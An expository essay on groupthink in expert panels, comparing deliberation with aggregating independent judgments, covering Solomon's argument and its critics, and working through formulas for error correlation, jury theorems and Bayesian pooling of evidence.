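# Groupthink in Deliberating Expert Groups and the Aggregation of Independent Judgments

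## What deliberation, aggregation and groupthink mean

An organisation that needs one answer from several experts can let them talk until they settle on one, or it can ask each of them separately and combine the replies by a rule. Courts, cabinets, company boards and scientific panels mostly talk. Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they should. In *Group Judgments* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion itself can lead groups into error. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that deliberation harms science by producing groupthink and suppressing dissent, a view that *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* rejects as too extreme.

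Suppose a hospital asks five engineers how likely its backup generator is to fail at the next power cut. Each first writes down an estimate in private. Karl, the most senior, writes 5 percent, Ines and Paul write 10, Omar writes 15 and Ruth writes 40. Ruth's estimate is high because she alone has read a log showing that the generator failed two of its last five test starts. The five then meet, with instructions to report a single number, and an hour later they report 10 percent.

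### The basic terms

Ruth's log is private information, which is evidence that only one member has. Her estimate of 40 percent is dissent, a judgment that differs from the prevailing one, even if she never mentions it in the meeting.

Aggregation means combining separately given judgments by a rule. The hospital could have stopped after the private round and combined the five estimates. Their mean is 16 percent and their median (the middle number) is 10 percent, so the choice of rule matters. Sunstein reports a more extreme case, in which a small group of law professors at the University of Chicago guessed the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle. The right answer was four million pounds, but their median guess was 200,000 and their mean was nearly 56 million because of one wild guess. Neither rule can produce a reliable answer when hardly anyone in the group knows anything about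 the subject. Voting is also a form of aggregation, and so is a market in which people trade a contract that pays a dollar if some event happens, with the price serving as the event's probability.

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons and evidence among members before they give a judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) note in *Social Epistemology* that it can come before aggregation or replace it. The engineers could talk for an hour, go back to their desks, write new private numbers and let a clerk take the mean. Unlike averaging, talk can bring private information into the open, expose a bad argument, or change the question when someone thinks of a new option. Suppose Ruth knows about the generator's failed tests, and Ines knows that a mechanic replaced its starter battery afterwards. Averaging their estimates of 40 and 10 does not give the estimate of someone who knew both facts.

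Consensus is a single judgment that all or nearly all members accept, though they can accept it without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains that philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to believe something. On the simplest view, a group believes whatever all or almost all of its members believe. Margaret Gilbert holds instead that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body, which they can do while privately thinking otherwise. Critics reply that this describes what a group accepts, not what it believes. On either view, someone who reads in the engineers' report that "the panel's estimate is 10 percent" may not learn what the panellists think. Similarly, the mean estimate is 16 percent, although nobody in the group holds that the risk is 16 percent.

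Judgments are independent when one person's error does not help predict another's. Keeping people apart does not guarantee this. If Karl, Ines, Paul and Omar all began from the same overly optimistic manufacturer's brochure, their four low numbers are closer to one opinion than to four. Dietrich and Spiekermann list shared evidence, shared theoretical paradigms and even room temperature among the things that break independence. Sunstein imagines people guessing how many beans are in a jar of 800 after the experimenter mentions that he is asking 250 people. The 250 has nothing to do with the beans, but it will probably lower all the guesses.

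These two sources differ on how much such failures matter. Both discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes between two options. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Sunstein, citing earlier work, calls the theorem robust when voters' chances of being right are related, as they may be among people with similar training. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the near-certainty depends on independence, because voters who share the same limited evidence cannot overcome its limits, however many of them vote. On their account, larger groups can still do better than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. For expert panels, their caution seems the better guide, since specialists in one field have often read the same things. How much each extra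 expert adds depends on error correlation, the degree to which members err in the same direction.

### Talking, agreeing and seeing other people's answers

People who complain about committees often treat discussion, the requirement to agree, and members learning what the others think before giving their own answers as the same thing. A group can do any one of these without the other two.

The engineers could talk without having to agree if the hospital let each of them file a final number. They could also talk without learning each other's answers, by discussing test logs and repair records but keeping their percentages to themselves. They could see each other's numbers on a screen, in silence, without having to agree. Finally, they could be required to agree without talking or seeing each other's answers, if a clerk collected secret slips, announced only whether they matched, and repeated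 the ballot until they did. Nobody would run a panel that way, but it shows that requiring one number is separate from discussion and from sharing answers.

Psychologists built something close to the silent screen in the 1950s. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students pick which of three lines matched a given line. On 12 of every 18 trials, the other three participants gave the same plainly wrong answer. In one version, those three were stooges sitting in the room. In another, each student sat behind a partition, could not talk to anyone, and saw what were supposedly the others' answers as lights on a panel. Over two series of 18 trials, students made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the others' wrong answers in the room and 5.9 behind the partition. People who judge such lines alone average well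 under one error, according to Solomon Asch, whose experiment Deutsch and Gerard had adapted. Most of the errors therefore came from merely seeing the others' answers, with no discussion and no instruction to agree. The partition might have reduced errors further if all the students had realised that it made them anonymous.

Two variations are relevant to running a panel. When the students behind partitions were told that they belonged to a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, their errors rose to 12.5. When students instead wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, errors behind the partition fell to 1.4, whether or not they signed the sheet. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial helped less, with 3.9 errors. Each of these conditions had only 11 to 15 students. The task also differs from expert judgment because the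 students could see the right answer themselves and had nothing to learn from the other answers, whereas an engineer's colleagues usually have useful knowledge.

### Why a dissenter stays quiet

Deutsch and Gerard designed their variations to separate two kinds of influence. Informational influence is accepting what other people say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is going along with what other people expect. They attributed the jump to 12.5 errors to normative influence. Consistent with this, seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group, while none of the students without a group did. But the prize may also have given students some reason to think the others were trying harder, and so to trust them more.

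Sunstein applies the same distinction to silence. Ruth's silence about the log is informational if she says nothing because her four competent colleagues sound relaxed, and she infers that they have seen it too or know something that explains it away. It is reputational if she is fairly sure they are wrong but keeps quiet because Karl dislikes alarmists and has a say in promotions. Sunstein adds that people may also keep quiet simply because the burden of speaking up falls on them, while most of the benefit of a better decision goes to others.

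Informational silence can be rational for each person and still bad for the group. In a variant of the example, each engineer holds one modest piece of evidence, all of equal weight, and Karl goes round the table asking whether the generator is safe. Karl says it is, and so does Ines. Paul's evidence points the other way, but it is one piece against what look like two, so he says "safe" as well. Paul would have said "safe" whatever he knew, so Omar and Ruth learn nothing from his answer. They are in the same position he was, and they also say "safe". All five have agreed on the evidence of two people at most. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this process an informational cascade, and nobody in its model wishes to conform.

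*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a reputational version, in which people repeat what seems to be the dominant belief to win approval, whatever they actually think. The two versions look alike from outside because unpopular views drop out of public discussion in both. They also reinforce each other. If Omar keeps quiet out of fear, Paul may take Omar's silence as evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

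Whether Ruth should defer at all is a question of what philosophers call peer disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views. One is that people should give an equally competent person's opinion the same weight as their own. The other is Thomas Kelly's reply that someone who has read the evidence correctly need not give equal weight to someone who has misread it. For the group, when Ruth defers matters at least as much as whether she does. If all five engineers announce their private estimates and each then weights them equally, they all arrive at 16 percent, and Ruth's log has affected the result. If she hears the other four first and averages their estimates with her own, she announces 16 percent instead of 40. The mean of the announced estimates is then about 11 percent, and the others never learn that she was seriously worried.

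In its technical sense, groupthink is narrower than either kind of silence. The psychologist Irving Janis, studying foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, defined it in *Groupthink* as a way of thinking that takes hold in a cohesive group when members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He distinguished it from fear of punishment. On his account, members of a close group feel freer to speak because they feel accepted, but they also feel an inner pressure to avoid disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. If Ruth were affected by groupthink, she would have half persuaded herself that the log was unimportant, rather than deliberately keeping quiet about it. Sunstein, by contrast, expects cohesion to make ordinary social pressure stronger.

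Five near-strangers who defer to a senior engineer can lose information without any groupthink in Janis's sense. Janis thought that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any member working alone. The popular use of the word "groupthink" is much looser, and Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complains that textbooks and the press have presented the theory as established fact.

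### What agreement leaves open

Several different meetings could have produced the engineers' 10 percent. In one, Ruth assumes the others know about the failed tests and doesn't mention them. In another, she keeps quiet because she is afraid of Karl. In a third, she shows the others the log, Ines explains that the failures came from a battery the mechanic has since replaced, and Ruth is convinced and lowers her estimate to 10 percent. In this third meeting, deliberation works as it should. But the minutes of all three could be identical, recording only that the panel discussed the matter and agreed on 10 percent.

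*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses formal models to compare people who can see all the evidence earlier people had with people who can see only what earlier people chose. The members of each group end up choosing alike. Those who see the evidence eventually settle on the correct choice, while those who see only choices often settle on the wrong one. An observer who knows only that everyone in a group agrees therefore cannot tell which kind of group it is.

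Strong conviction is not a reliable sign that a group is right. Sunstein reports that people who have talked together usually end up closer in opinion and more confident, whether or not they are right. In one early study he cites, people judged whether others were lying. They were right 48 percent of the time before discussion and about as often after it, and roughly as many people moved toward error as toward the correct answer.

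The hospital would learn more from two additional records than from the minutes alone. One is a private number from each engineer after the meeting. Ruth would still write 40 if she had kept quiet out of fear, but 10 if she had deferred or been convinced. The other is a list of the evidence people mentioned, which separates persuasion from deference because the others learn about the log only in the meeting where Ines persuades Ruth. These records could still miss someone who has talked herself out of a doubt for the sake of harmony, since she will write 10 in private and mean it. Her private number from before the meeting would at least show that she once had the doubt. Deutsch and Gerard thought their wipe-clean pad worked partly by stopping students from misremembering their own first judgment.

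All of this matters only if the aim is accuracy. A hospital might also want an estimate that its staff will support, and Sunstein grants that this can justify losing a little accuracy when not much depends on the answer. But accuracy is the usual reason for consulting experts, and it is hard to judge from a single case. If the generator failed once, that would neither refute an estimate of 10 percent nor confirm one of 40. Comparing procedures takes many questions with known answers. It also requires looking at what the members knew, because the procedure that comes closer to the truth can differ even when the five private estimates are the same. If the mechanic did replace the battery, the engineers who discussed it reached a better estimate than the mean of 16 percent. If he did not, and Ruth's log is still a fair guide, 16 is too low but closer than 10.

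## Solomon's argument for aggregation over agreement, and the replies

In *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2006 paper on how scientists reach their views, Solomon argued against the idea that deliberation brings people closer to the truth than the same people would get by reasoning alone. She found versions of this idea in Plato, John Stuart Mill, Karl Popper and the contemporary philosopher Helen Longino. Ritola rejects part of her argument in *Deliberative Democracy, the Deliberating Agent, and Critical Thinking*.

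The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders of discussion believe that it corrects errors, exposes hidden assumptions and passes on evidence.
2. In practice, discussion often does the reverse. Groups preserve or enlarge their errors, and members hold back dissent and relevant data.
3. Combining judgments that people have reached separately keeps the dissent and the data in play.
4. Dissent is valuable even if nobody discusses it, because it keeps information available.

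Solomon uses these premises to support a practical preference for aggregation and a philosophical conclusion about what justifies a belief. Someone could accept that committees suppress evidence but deny that averaging preserves it, so each premise needs its own defence.

### Discussion as a way to correct errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* explains that Mill valued criticism for improving theories, and Popper for eliminating false ones. Longino (1996) gives a reason that is harder for advocates of averaging to answer. She argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, so the same data can be evidence for different hypotheses in different contexts. Ruth's log of failed test starts, for instance, is evidence about the next power cut only if test starts resemble real ones. If all five engineers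 assume that they do, all five estimates depend on that assumption, and so does any average of them. Longino's remedy is criticism among scientists with different points of view, which keeps one person's preferences from determining what everyone assumes.

Solomon doubts that real exchanges work this way. Longino can reply that she endorses only exchanges in which participants treat one another as competent reasoners and are willing to revise their own beliefs. A meeting in which everyone defers to Karl fails that test. This reply defends the theory but doesn't show how many real groups meet its conditions.

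Sunstein goes further, arguing that even people who deliberate as equals, honestly and without strategic motives, can make serious mistakes. Respect for colleagues' judgment helped start the engineers' cascade. But the engineers had exchanged only verdicts, and Longino is concerned with the exchange of reasons. Much of this dispute therefore depends on whether people in meetings give their reasons or mostly announce conclusions.

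Some groups have gained by hearing from more people. *When Difference Makes A Difference* (Wylie, 2006) describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of community groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of forest products, but the groups had largely excluded them from decisions. When the groups found ways to include what the women knew, the whole community benefited. The case supports including people with different experience more clearly than it supports discussion, since a survey of the women might also have collected some of that knowledge.

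Ritola's main reply is that Solomon's evidence shows that deliberation is vulnerable, but not that it is generally unreliable. Perception, memory and testimony also fail in known ways, yet few people conclude that they can never justify a belief. Nobody has shown that deliberation goes wrong more often than not, or that it falls below some reasonable standard of accuracy. This is a good answer to the claim that groupthink discredits deliberation altogether. It is less useful to an organisation choosing between deliberation and aggregating independent judgments, because a method that usually works can still be the worse of the two. Ritola grants that deliberation is not necessarily better than having the same people reflect and answer independently.

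Ritola also cites a study by Maija Setälä, Kimmo Grönlund and Kaisa Herne of citizens deliberating about nuclear power. Some groups ended their discussion with a secret ballot, and others had to write a common statement. If the need to agree creates social pressure, it should have appeared in the groups that wrote a statement, but the researchers found no systematic evidence of it. The meetings were carefully run, with expert information, rules of procedure, an impartial moderator and members from different parts of society. Because both kinds of group held discussions, the study tests the effect of requiring agreement and provides little evidence about the effect of discussion itself. It also does not show that either kind of group was right about nuclear power.

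### Discussion and the suppression of dissent

Solomon and Sunstein both draw partly on Janis for the claim that groups often make things worse. Sunstein adds a longer list of failures, which he traces to deference and fear of disapproval. Groups amplify their members' errors, dwell on facts that everyone already has (the problem studied in hidden-profile experiments) and fall into cascades. They also polarise, meaning that members tend to hold a more extreme version of their initial leaning after talking. Sunstein (2006), in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, warns that polarisation can lead even rational people to unjustified extremes.

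Sunstein's evidence on polarisation includes the votes of American federal judges. Republican and Democratic appointees both vote in an especially ideological way when they sit only with judges appointed by presidents of the same party. This is striking in trained professionals who must give reasons, but it shows that their votes shifted, not that they were mistaken. Some polarisation may be reasonable. Ritola notes, and Sunstein agrees, that a person who learns that several others reached the same conclusion from different starting points has a reason to be more confident. Polarisation becomes an error when people give the agreement too much weight, for instance when everyone started from the same weak evidence.

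Solomon's own example from science is the biophysicist Luca Turin's theory of smell, on which the nose recognises a molecule partly by how it vibrates. Wylie reports that Solomon credits the theory with empirical successes and theoretical promise, and asks why so few scientists took it up. Solomon's explanation involves professional rewards, the cultures of different disciplines and clashes between strong personalities. The example fits her claim that scientific communities can neglect a dissenter, but it is weaker evidence against deliberation, because most of those causes would operate even if the scientists never met.

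K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, makes a more general objection of this kind in *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014). He argues that the consensus in a scientific specialty does not result from deliberation. If that is right, findings about committees and cabinets cannot explain how a whole specialty comes to agree, and Solomon has applied the groupthink research at the wrong scale. Wray's argument also counts against the view that deliberation produces scientific agreement. It does not answer Solomon's criticism of expert panels, because their members do deliberate together.

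Wray thinks groupthink research applies to research teams, but unevenly. When a team needs to generate possible solutions, he considers groupthink a genuine threat and advises letting members work alone. When it must evaluate several proposals and choose a course of action, he thinks groupthink is less likely and interaction helps. The advice to generate ideas alone is easy to follow and has little downside. His claim about evaluation is more doubtful. Deutsch and Gerard's students went along with wrong answers even though they only had to choose among options. Hidden-profile experiments likewise usually ask groups to choose among options the experimenter supplies. Wray may still be right that evaluation is the safer stage, but it isn't safe enough for a panel to skip private first answers.

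Deborah Tollefsen's reply, in *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, concerns small research teams. She accepts that groups can suppress dissent, but draws on the literature on group dynamics for ways to limit the effects of groupthink, and calls herself cautiously optimistic about deliberation in some scientific settings. She starts from what people need to act together. According to Wylie, Tollefsen distinguishes dissent that a cooperative group can tolerate from dissent that destroys its capacity for teamwork, and holds that how much dissent a group can tolerate depends on how it coheres and how strongly. A chemist might doubt that a result is real and still help to repeat the experiment, but one who rejects the project's purpose probably can't stay on the team. Tollefsen also proposes ways to ensure that a team hears internal dissent and outside criticism.

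Tollefsen and her opponents disagree less than her description of two extremes suggests. Ritola stresses that neither Solomon nor Sunstein considers these failures unavoidable, and that Solomon says groups need some structure to prevent them, while calling for more research on which structure works. Sunstein says he wants to improve deliberation rather than end it. He suggests collecting anonymous statements of belief before the discussion, assigning roles to members, and prompting them to think critically instead of cooperatively. He also recommends asking people to improve the group's decision rather than to be right individually. In the cascade, Paul gave the answer most likely to be correct given what he had heard. If he had cared only about the group's final answer, he would have done better to report his own contrary evidence so that Omar and Ruth could use it.

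Tollefsen's argument does not establish how often research teams use such remedies. This matters because Solomon's premise is about what often happens, and a remedy that works well in principle may be rare in practice.

Some suppression of disagreement doesn't involve members influencing one another's beliefs. Wylie summarises the philosopher John Beatty's account of an elite panel of Cold War scientists who had to set maximum acceptable levels of radiation exposure. Their estimates varied widely, and nobody had persuaded the dissenters to change their minds. They still accepted a joint report that gave unified answers, hid the disagreement and left out important information about the uncertainties behind it. The scientists wanted to protect the credibility of science at a time of public ambivalence about nuclear research and genetics, and they worried that political interests would otherwise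 displace the science. The panel could have held the same discussions and published each member's estimate, so the case counts against the single agreed answer, not against deliberation.

### What aggregation preserves

Sunstein's favourite alternative is a prediction market. Suppose the hospital's engineers can trade a contract that pays a dollar if the generator fails at the next power cut, and that it currently costs 10 cents. Ruth, who has read the log, thinks it is worth 40 cents, so she expects to gain 30 cents on each one she buys at that price. Her buying pushes up the price, which then reflects some of what she knows. She doesn't have to persuade anyone, and in an anonymous market Karl never finds out who thinks the generator is unreliable. In a meeting, most of the benefit of revealing her view goes to other people, but in the market she also profits from it. The names in Sunstein's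 2006 title refer to this contrast between markets and discussion. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets gather knowledge scattered among many people, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas is a leading theorist of reasoned public discussion.

The market rewards traders for acting on information, not for sharing it. Other traders see that the price has risen but do not learn about the log. While Ruth is still buying, she has a reason to keep it to herself. Ines, who knows that the mechanic replaced the starter battery, can't tell Ruth that her information is out of date unless the two of them talk. According to Ritola, Sunstein also concedes that prediction markets have failed when there was little information to gather, and that they seem poorly suited to questions of value. They also need an event that settles the bets. Sunstein deliberately concentrates on questions with demonstrably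 correct answers, whereas the scientists in Solomon's work are often choosing between theories with no set date for deciding which is right. His case for markets therefore gives only limited support to her case about science.

Simpler forms of aggregation can lose dissent too. If Ruth had never read the log and had written 10 percent like Ines and Paul, the mean of the five estimates would have been 10 percent. Her actual estimate raised it to 16, so the log had a diluted effect. The median is 10 percent either way. If the clerk reports only the median, the group's answer loses Ruth's private information as completely as if she had said nothing in a meeting. The clerk can preserve that information only by also publishing the individual estimates.

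The problem gets worse when a group must answer several connected questions. Suppose three engineers vote on whether the battery is sound, whether the fuel is clean and whether the generator will start, and all agree that it will start if and only if the battery is sound and the fuel is clean. The first engineer votes yes on all three questions. The second trusts the battery but not the fuel, and the third trusts the fuel but not the battery, so both say the generator will not start. The group therefore concludes, by two votes to one each time, that the battery is sound, that the fuel is clean and that the generator will not start. These conclusions contradict the condition that all three engineers accept, even though each engineer's own answers are consistent with it.

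Solomon knew about this difficulty before she wrote her 2006 paper. Solomon (2005), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, describes a general theorem by Christian List and Philip Pettit. They proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments while meeting four conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It gives a verdict on every question.
- It counts every person equally.
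- It decides every question by the same rule.

Solomon also accepts that different methods of aggregation give different results and that none is obviously best. She cites the American presidential election of 2000, in which Al Gore won the popular vote and George W. Bush the electoral vote. A panel that needs only one probability escapes the contradiction, but it still has to choose between rules such as the mean and the median. Groups that talk before voting may also face the contradiction, though they have a chance to notice it and ask who is wrong about the fuel.

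Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, attack the third premise more directly, with a mathematical model of voting with and without prior discussion. They identify three failures that successful deliberation reduces. Voters who have not talked overcount evidence that many of them share, ignore that some people have more evidence than others, and miss what separate pieces of evidence imply together. The last failure affects Ruth and Ines. The model also partly supports Solomon, because it contains five systematic exceptions in which deliberation makes the majority less competent, always by making the overcounting worse. *Collective Intelligence* disagrees with her more strongly, calling simple aggregation a poor substitute for deliberation except in limited circumstances.

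The premise is most convincing when each person's evidence bears on the answer separately, so that a number can express most of what that person knows, and least convincing when one person's fact changes the meaning of another's.

### Dissent that nobody discusses

Solomon values dissent even without discussion, because it keeps information available, and she does not think scientists should be trying to agree. She rejects the traditional view that dissent is useful because it provokes criticism, which sharpens people's views and eventually leads them to agree.

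The background to Solomon's argument is her book *Social Empiricism* (2001). According to the Philosophy of Science Association's *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022), the book holds that dissent is normal in science and that views should be spread across a research community in proportion to their relative empirical success. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, explain that empirical success here includes predicting new phenomena, explaining known ones, and controlling natural processes.

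Suppose that one theory has six empirical successes, a rival has three different ones and a third theory has none. If scientists were divided in proportion to these successes, a cruder rule than anything Solomon proposes, a field of 90 should have about 60 working on the first theory, 30 on the second and none on the third. If all 90 worked on the first theory, no one would follow up the three findings that only the second can account for. Solomon considers consensus appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its field. She thinks the distinction between dissent and consensus has little importance for the pursuit of knowledge.

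Solomon calls anything that influences the direction of research a "decision vector". Decision vectors can be empirical, such as striking data or a successful new prediction, or non-empirical, such as conservatism, rivalry, peer pressure, deference to authority and a taste for elegant theories. She wants the empirical ones to favour each theory in proportion to its successes, and the non-empirical ones to favour all theories with some success equally. Individual scientists need not be impartial. A researcher who sticks with one theory mainly out of dislike for the people behind its rival may still help the field. Solomon does not expect this balance to arise by itself, so she makes science policy makers and funders responsible for correcting imbalances.

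Rolin and Wray object that her conclusion does not follow. Rivalry and stubbornness sometimes spread effort usefully, but as Solomon admits, they can also lead a whole community astray. She would need to show that such motives always help before concluding that philosophers should put no limits on them in individuals. Rolin and Wray think a scientist whose choice of theory is challenged has a duty to defend or revise it. They also doubt that policy makers can identify the influences Solomon wants them to balance.

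Aggregation also complicates the duty to answer challenges. Each engineer can defend their own estimate, but none of them believes the mean of 16 percent, so it is unclear who should defend it when the hospital's director asks where it came from. The natural solution is to publish the rule, the separate estimates and each person's reasons, but this adds work to a procedure that is attractive partly because it is simple.

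*The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticizes *Social Empiricism* on historical grounds, arguing that perhaps no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for appropriate consensus, not even plate tectonics, her own model case. If so, the standard cannot separate sound agreement from premature agreement. The paper also faults her for praising dissent without considering its use as a political tool, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. Solomon can partly answer this objection, since her theory gives no research effort to views without any empirical success. But someone has to judge which views those are, and the people who manufacture doubt will dispute the judgment.

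The argument about spreading effort has limited force for a panel. A research community can pursue two theories at once, but the hospital either buys a second generator or doesn't. Solomon later gave agreement a larger role where people must act. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), she recognises the importance of consensus in medicine and of the conferences where medical experts try to reach it. In a more recent article, *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, she writes that agreement among experts can be additional evidence for their conclusions, though it never amounts to certainty. How much it adds presumably depends on how they came to agree.

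### The step to externalism

Solomon also thinks that the failures of group reasoning support epistemological externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer could not discover by reflection, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. Internalists hold instead that people can tell whether they are justified by reflecting on their own state of mind, a formulation Solomon takes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm.

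As Ritola reconstructs the argument, Solomon first claims that the traditional picture of deliberation is internalist, because dialogue is supposed to make each person reflect on all the relevant evidence. She then argues that this shared reflection does not reliably produce good results, since it sometimes preserves or amplifies errors, and concludes that internalism is false.

Ritola replies that internalism is a view about what justifies a belief and does not imply that talking helps. A person can reflect alone, and internalism doesn't require people to be able to defend their beliefs to others. In a standard example Ritola uses, a shy schoolboy believes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 and remembers his good source for it, but cannot get the answer out when a teacher asks. His belief may still be justified. An internalist can also trust a prediction market after comparing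 enough of its past prices with what happened, because that record is a reason to believe the next price. Ritola concludes that Solomon should instead target the assumption that any deliberation improves reasoning.

The objection seems right, but Solomon's practical argument works without the disputed step. Externalists typically judge procedures by their results, but internalists can compare track records too.

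### Testing the premises

Whether externalism is true and whether science ought to aim at agreement are not empirical questions, so experiments on groups cannot settle them. The rest of the argument depends on how groups behave.

The claim that discussion often suppresses dissent and data is about frequency, so famous disasters cannot establish it. A broad sample of ordinary expert groups would count against it if members usually mentioned the evidence that only they had, and if their private judgments usually became more accurate after the meeting. If errors shrank only in groups with a moderator and private first answers, that would support Tollefsen without undermining Solomon's description of ordinary meetings.

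Testing the claim about aggregation requires questions with known answers, put to similar people with the same information. The claim would fail, at least for those questions, if groups that talked were regularly closer to the truth than the combined judgments of people who did not. The hardest test would use facts that mean little until someone puts them together. The claim would also matter much less if experts who never met made the same errors, because aggregation would then have little dissent to preserve.

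Solomon's claim about undiscussed dissent is the hardest to test, because nobody knows what scientists would have found if they had kept working on a theory they abandoned. Historical evidence could count against the claim if it showed that minority theories with a few early successes rarely contributed anything later, or that fields that converged early advanced faster than divided ones. That evidence would have to cover minority theories that absorbed years of funding and led nowhere, as well as those that were eventually vindicated.

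## Mathematical models of averaging and of discussion

Solomon's claim that aggregation preserves what people know is partly mathematical. Models of idealised people, whose errors and evidence follow stated rules, let us calculate how much of their knowledge an average, a vote or a discussion preserves. The results depend mostly on how strongly people's errors are correlated and on whether a number can convey the evidence behind it.

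### What each extra person adds to an average

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error is a bias b, which everyone shares, plus a variable part that averages zero over many questions. The variable part has variance s², so its typical size is s, and any two people's variable parts have correlation r. The error of the group's average is b plus the mean of the n variable parts.

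Squaring that sum and taking its expected value gives b² plus the variance of the mean, because the cross term averages zero. The variance of the mean is the total of n variances (each s²) and n(n−1) covariances (each rs²), divided by n². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

b² + s²[r + (1−r)/n]

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derive a more general version in which people can differ in bias, variance and weight.

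A larger group shrinks only the last term, (1−r)/n. Take 25 people with no bias and s = 10. If their errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is 100/25 = 4, so the average has a typical error of 2. If r = 0.3, it is 100 × (0.3 + 0.028) = 32.8, and the typical error is about 5.7. Three people with uncorrelated errors would do about as well. In general, n correlated estimates are worth n/[1 + (n−1)r] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r however many people join:

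| Error correlation | 5 people are worth | 25 people are worth | Unlimited people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from five members to 25 improves its average by less than adding one independent person would. Shared bias is worse, because averaging does not reduce it. If everyone's estimate is 5 too high on average, even an infinite crowd will be off by at least 5.

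Replacing an expert with a less accurate one who makes different mistakes can therefore make the group's average more accurate. If two experts each have a typical error of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a typical error of 8.9. Replacing the second expert with someone whose typical error is 12, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the first expert's, reduces that to 7.8. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the ideal crowd has negatively correlated errors, so that one member's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate.

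Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. A simple average of the whole group can hardly do worse than a random member by this standard, because the bracket in the formula is never greater than 1. When they reanalysed a study of sports bettors with biased information, the crowd was not especially accurate but still beat its members. This is a low standard for an organisation deciding whether to hold a meeting, because a good discussion might also beat a random member.

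The formula also shows how discussion can make the group's average less accurate even when it makes every member more accurate. Suppose discussion reduces s from 10 to 7 for each of the 25 people, but they also pick up one another's mistakes, which raises r from 0.3 to 0.8. The typical error of their average then rises from 5.7 to 6.3. At that correlation, s would have to fall below about 6.4 for the average to improve. If s fell to 5, the average's typical error would fall to 4.5.

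Someone watching the estimates converge could not tell these cases apart. The typical spread of estimates around their own mean is s√(1−r), which falls from 8.4 to 3.1 even in the example where the average gets worse. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of combining estimates from language models, Douven (2026) also distinguishes weakly correlated errors from spread among the estimates.

### Majority votes

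The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the exact conditions of Condorcet's theorem. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one-half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). For example, if each voter is right two times in three, a majority of three is right 74 percent of the time, a majority of five 79 percent, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9 percent.

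A secret ballot does not make voters independent, since they may all have heard the same lying witness. One response is to consider only cases with exactly the same shared evidence, where the remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But then the competence condition tends to fail, because when the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

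Misleading shared evidence limits how accurate a majority can be. Suppose that on five questions in six the shared evidence is sound, and each voter is right with probability 3/4. On the sixth it misleads, and each voter is right with probability only 1/4. Each voter is then right two times in three overall, and a majority vote among three voters is right 73 percent of the time. The majority in a very large group is right whenever the evidence is sound and wrong whenever it misleads, so its accuracy levels off at 83 percent.

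Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem with this kind of result. Under their theorem, education and deliberation have a purpose, because either might reveal what is wrong with the shared evidence. They seem to lack that purpose in Condorcet's original theorem, where enough voters will reach the truth anyway.

### How an average can lose evidence

The error formula models people as sources of noise, but they can also contribute evidence. When they do, the average of their judgments can be wrong even if nobody has made a mistake.

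Three experts each start by giving an event a 10 percent chance of happening. Each then sees a different piece of evidence that alone would justify raising the probability to 30 percent. The pieces are independent in the sense that, if we knew whether the event would happen, one piece would not help predict another. Each expert reports 30 percent, so the average is 30 percent.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, someone who had all three pieces of evidence would arrive at a probability of about 86 percent, far from the average. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The starting odds are 1 to 9 and each expert's final odds are 3 to 7, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.86. Multiplying the starting odds by 3.86 three times gives odds of about 6.4 to 1,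 which is the 86 percent. Averaging loses most of the group's information, even though every expert reported honestly and reasoned correctly.

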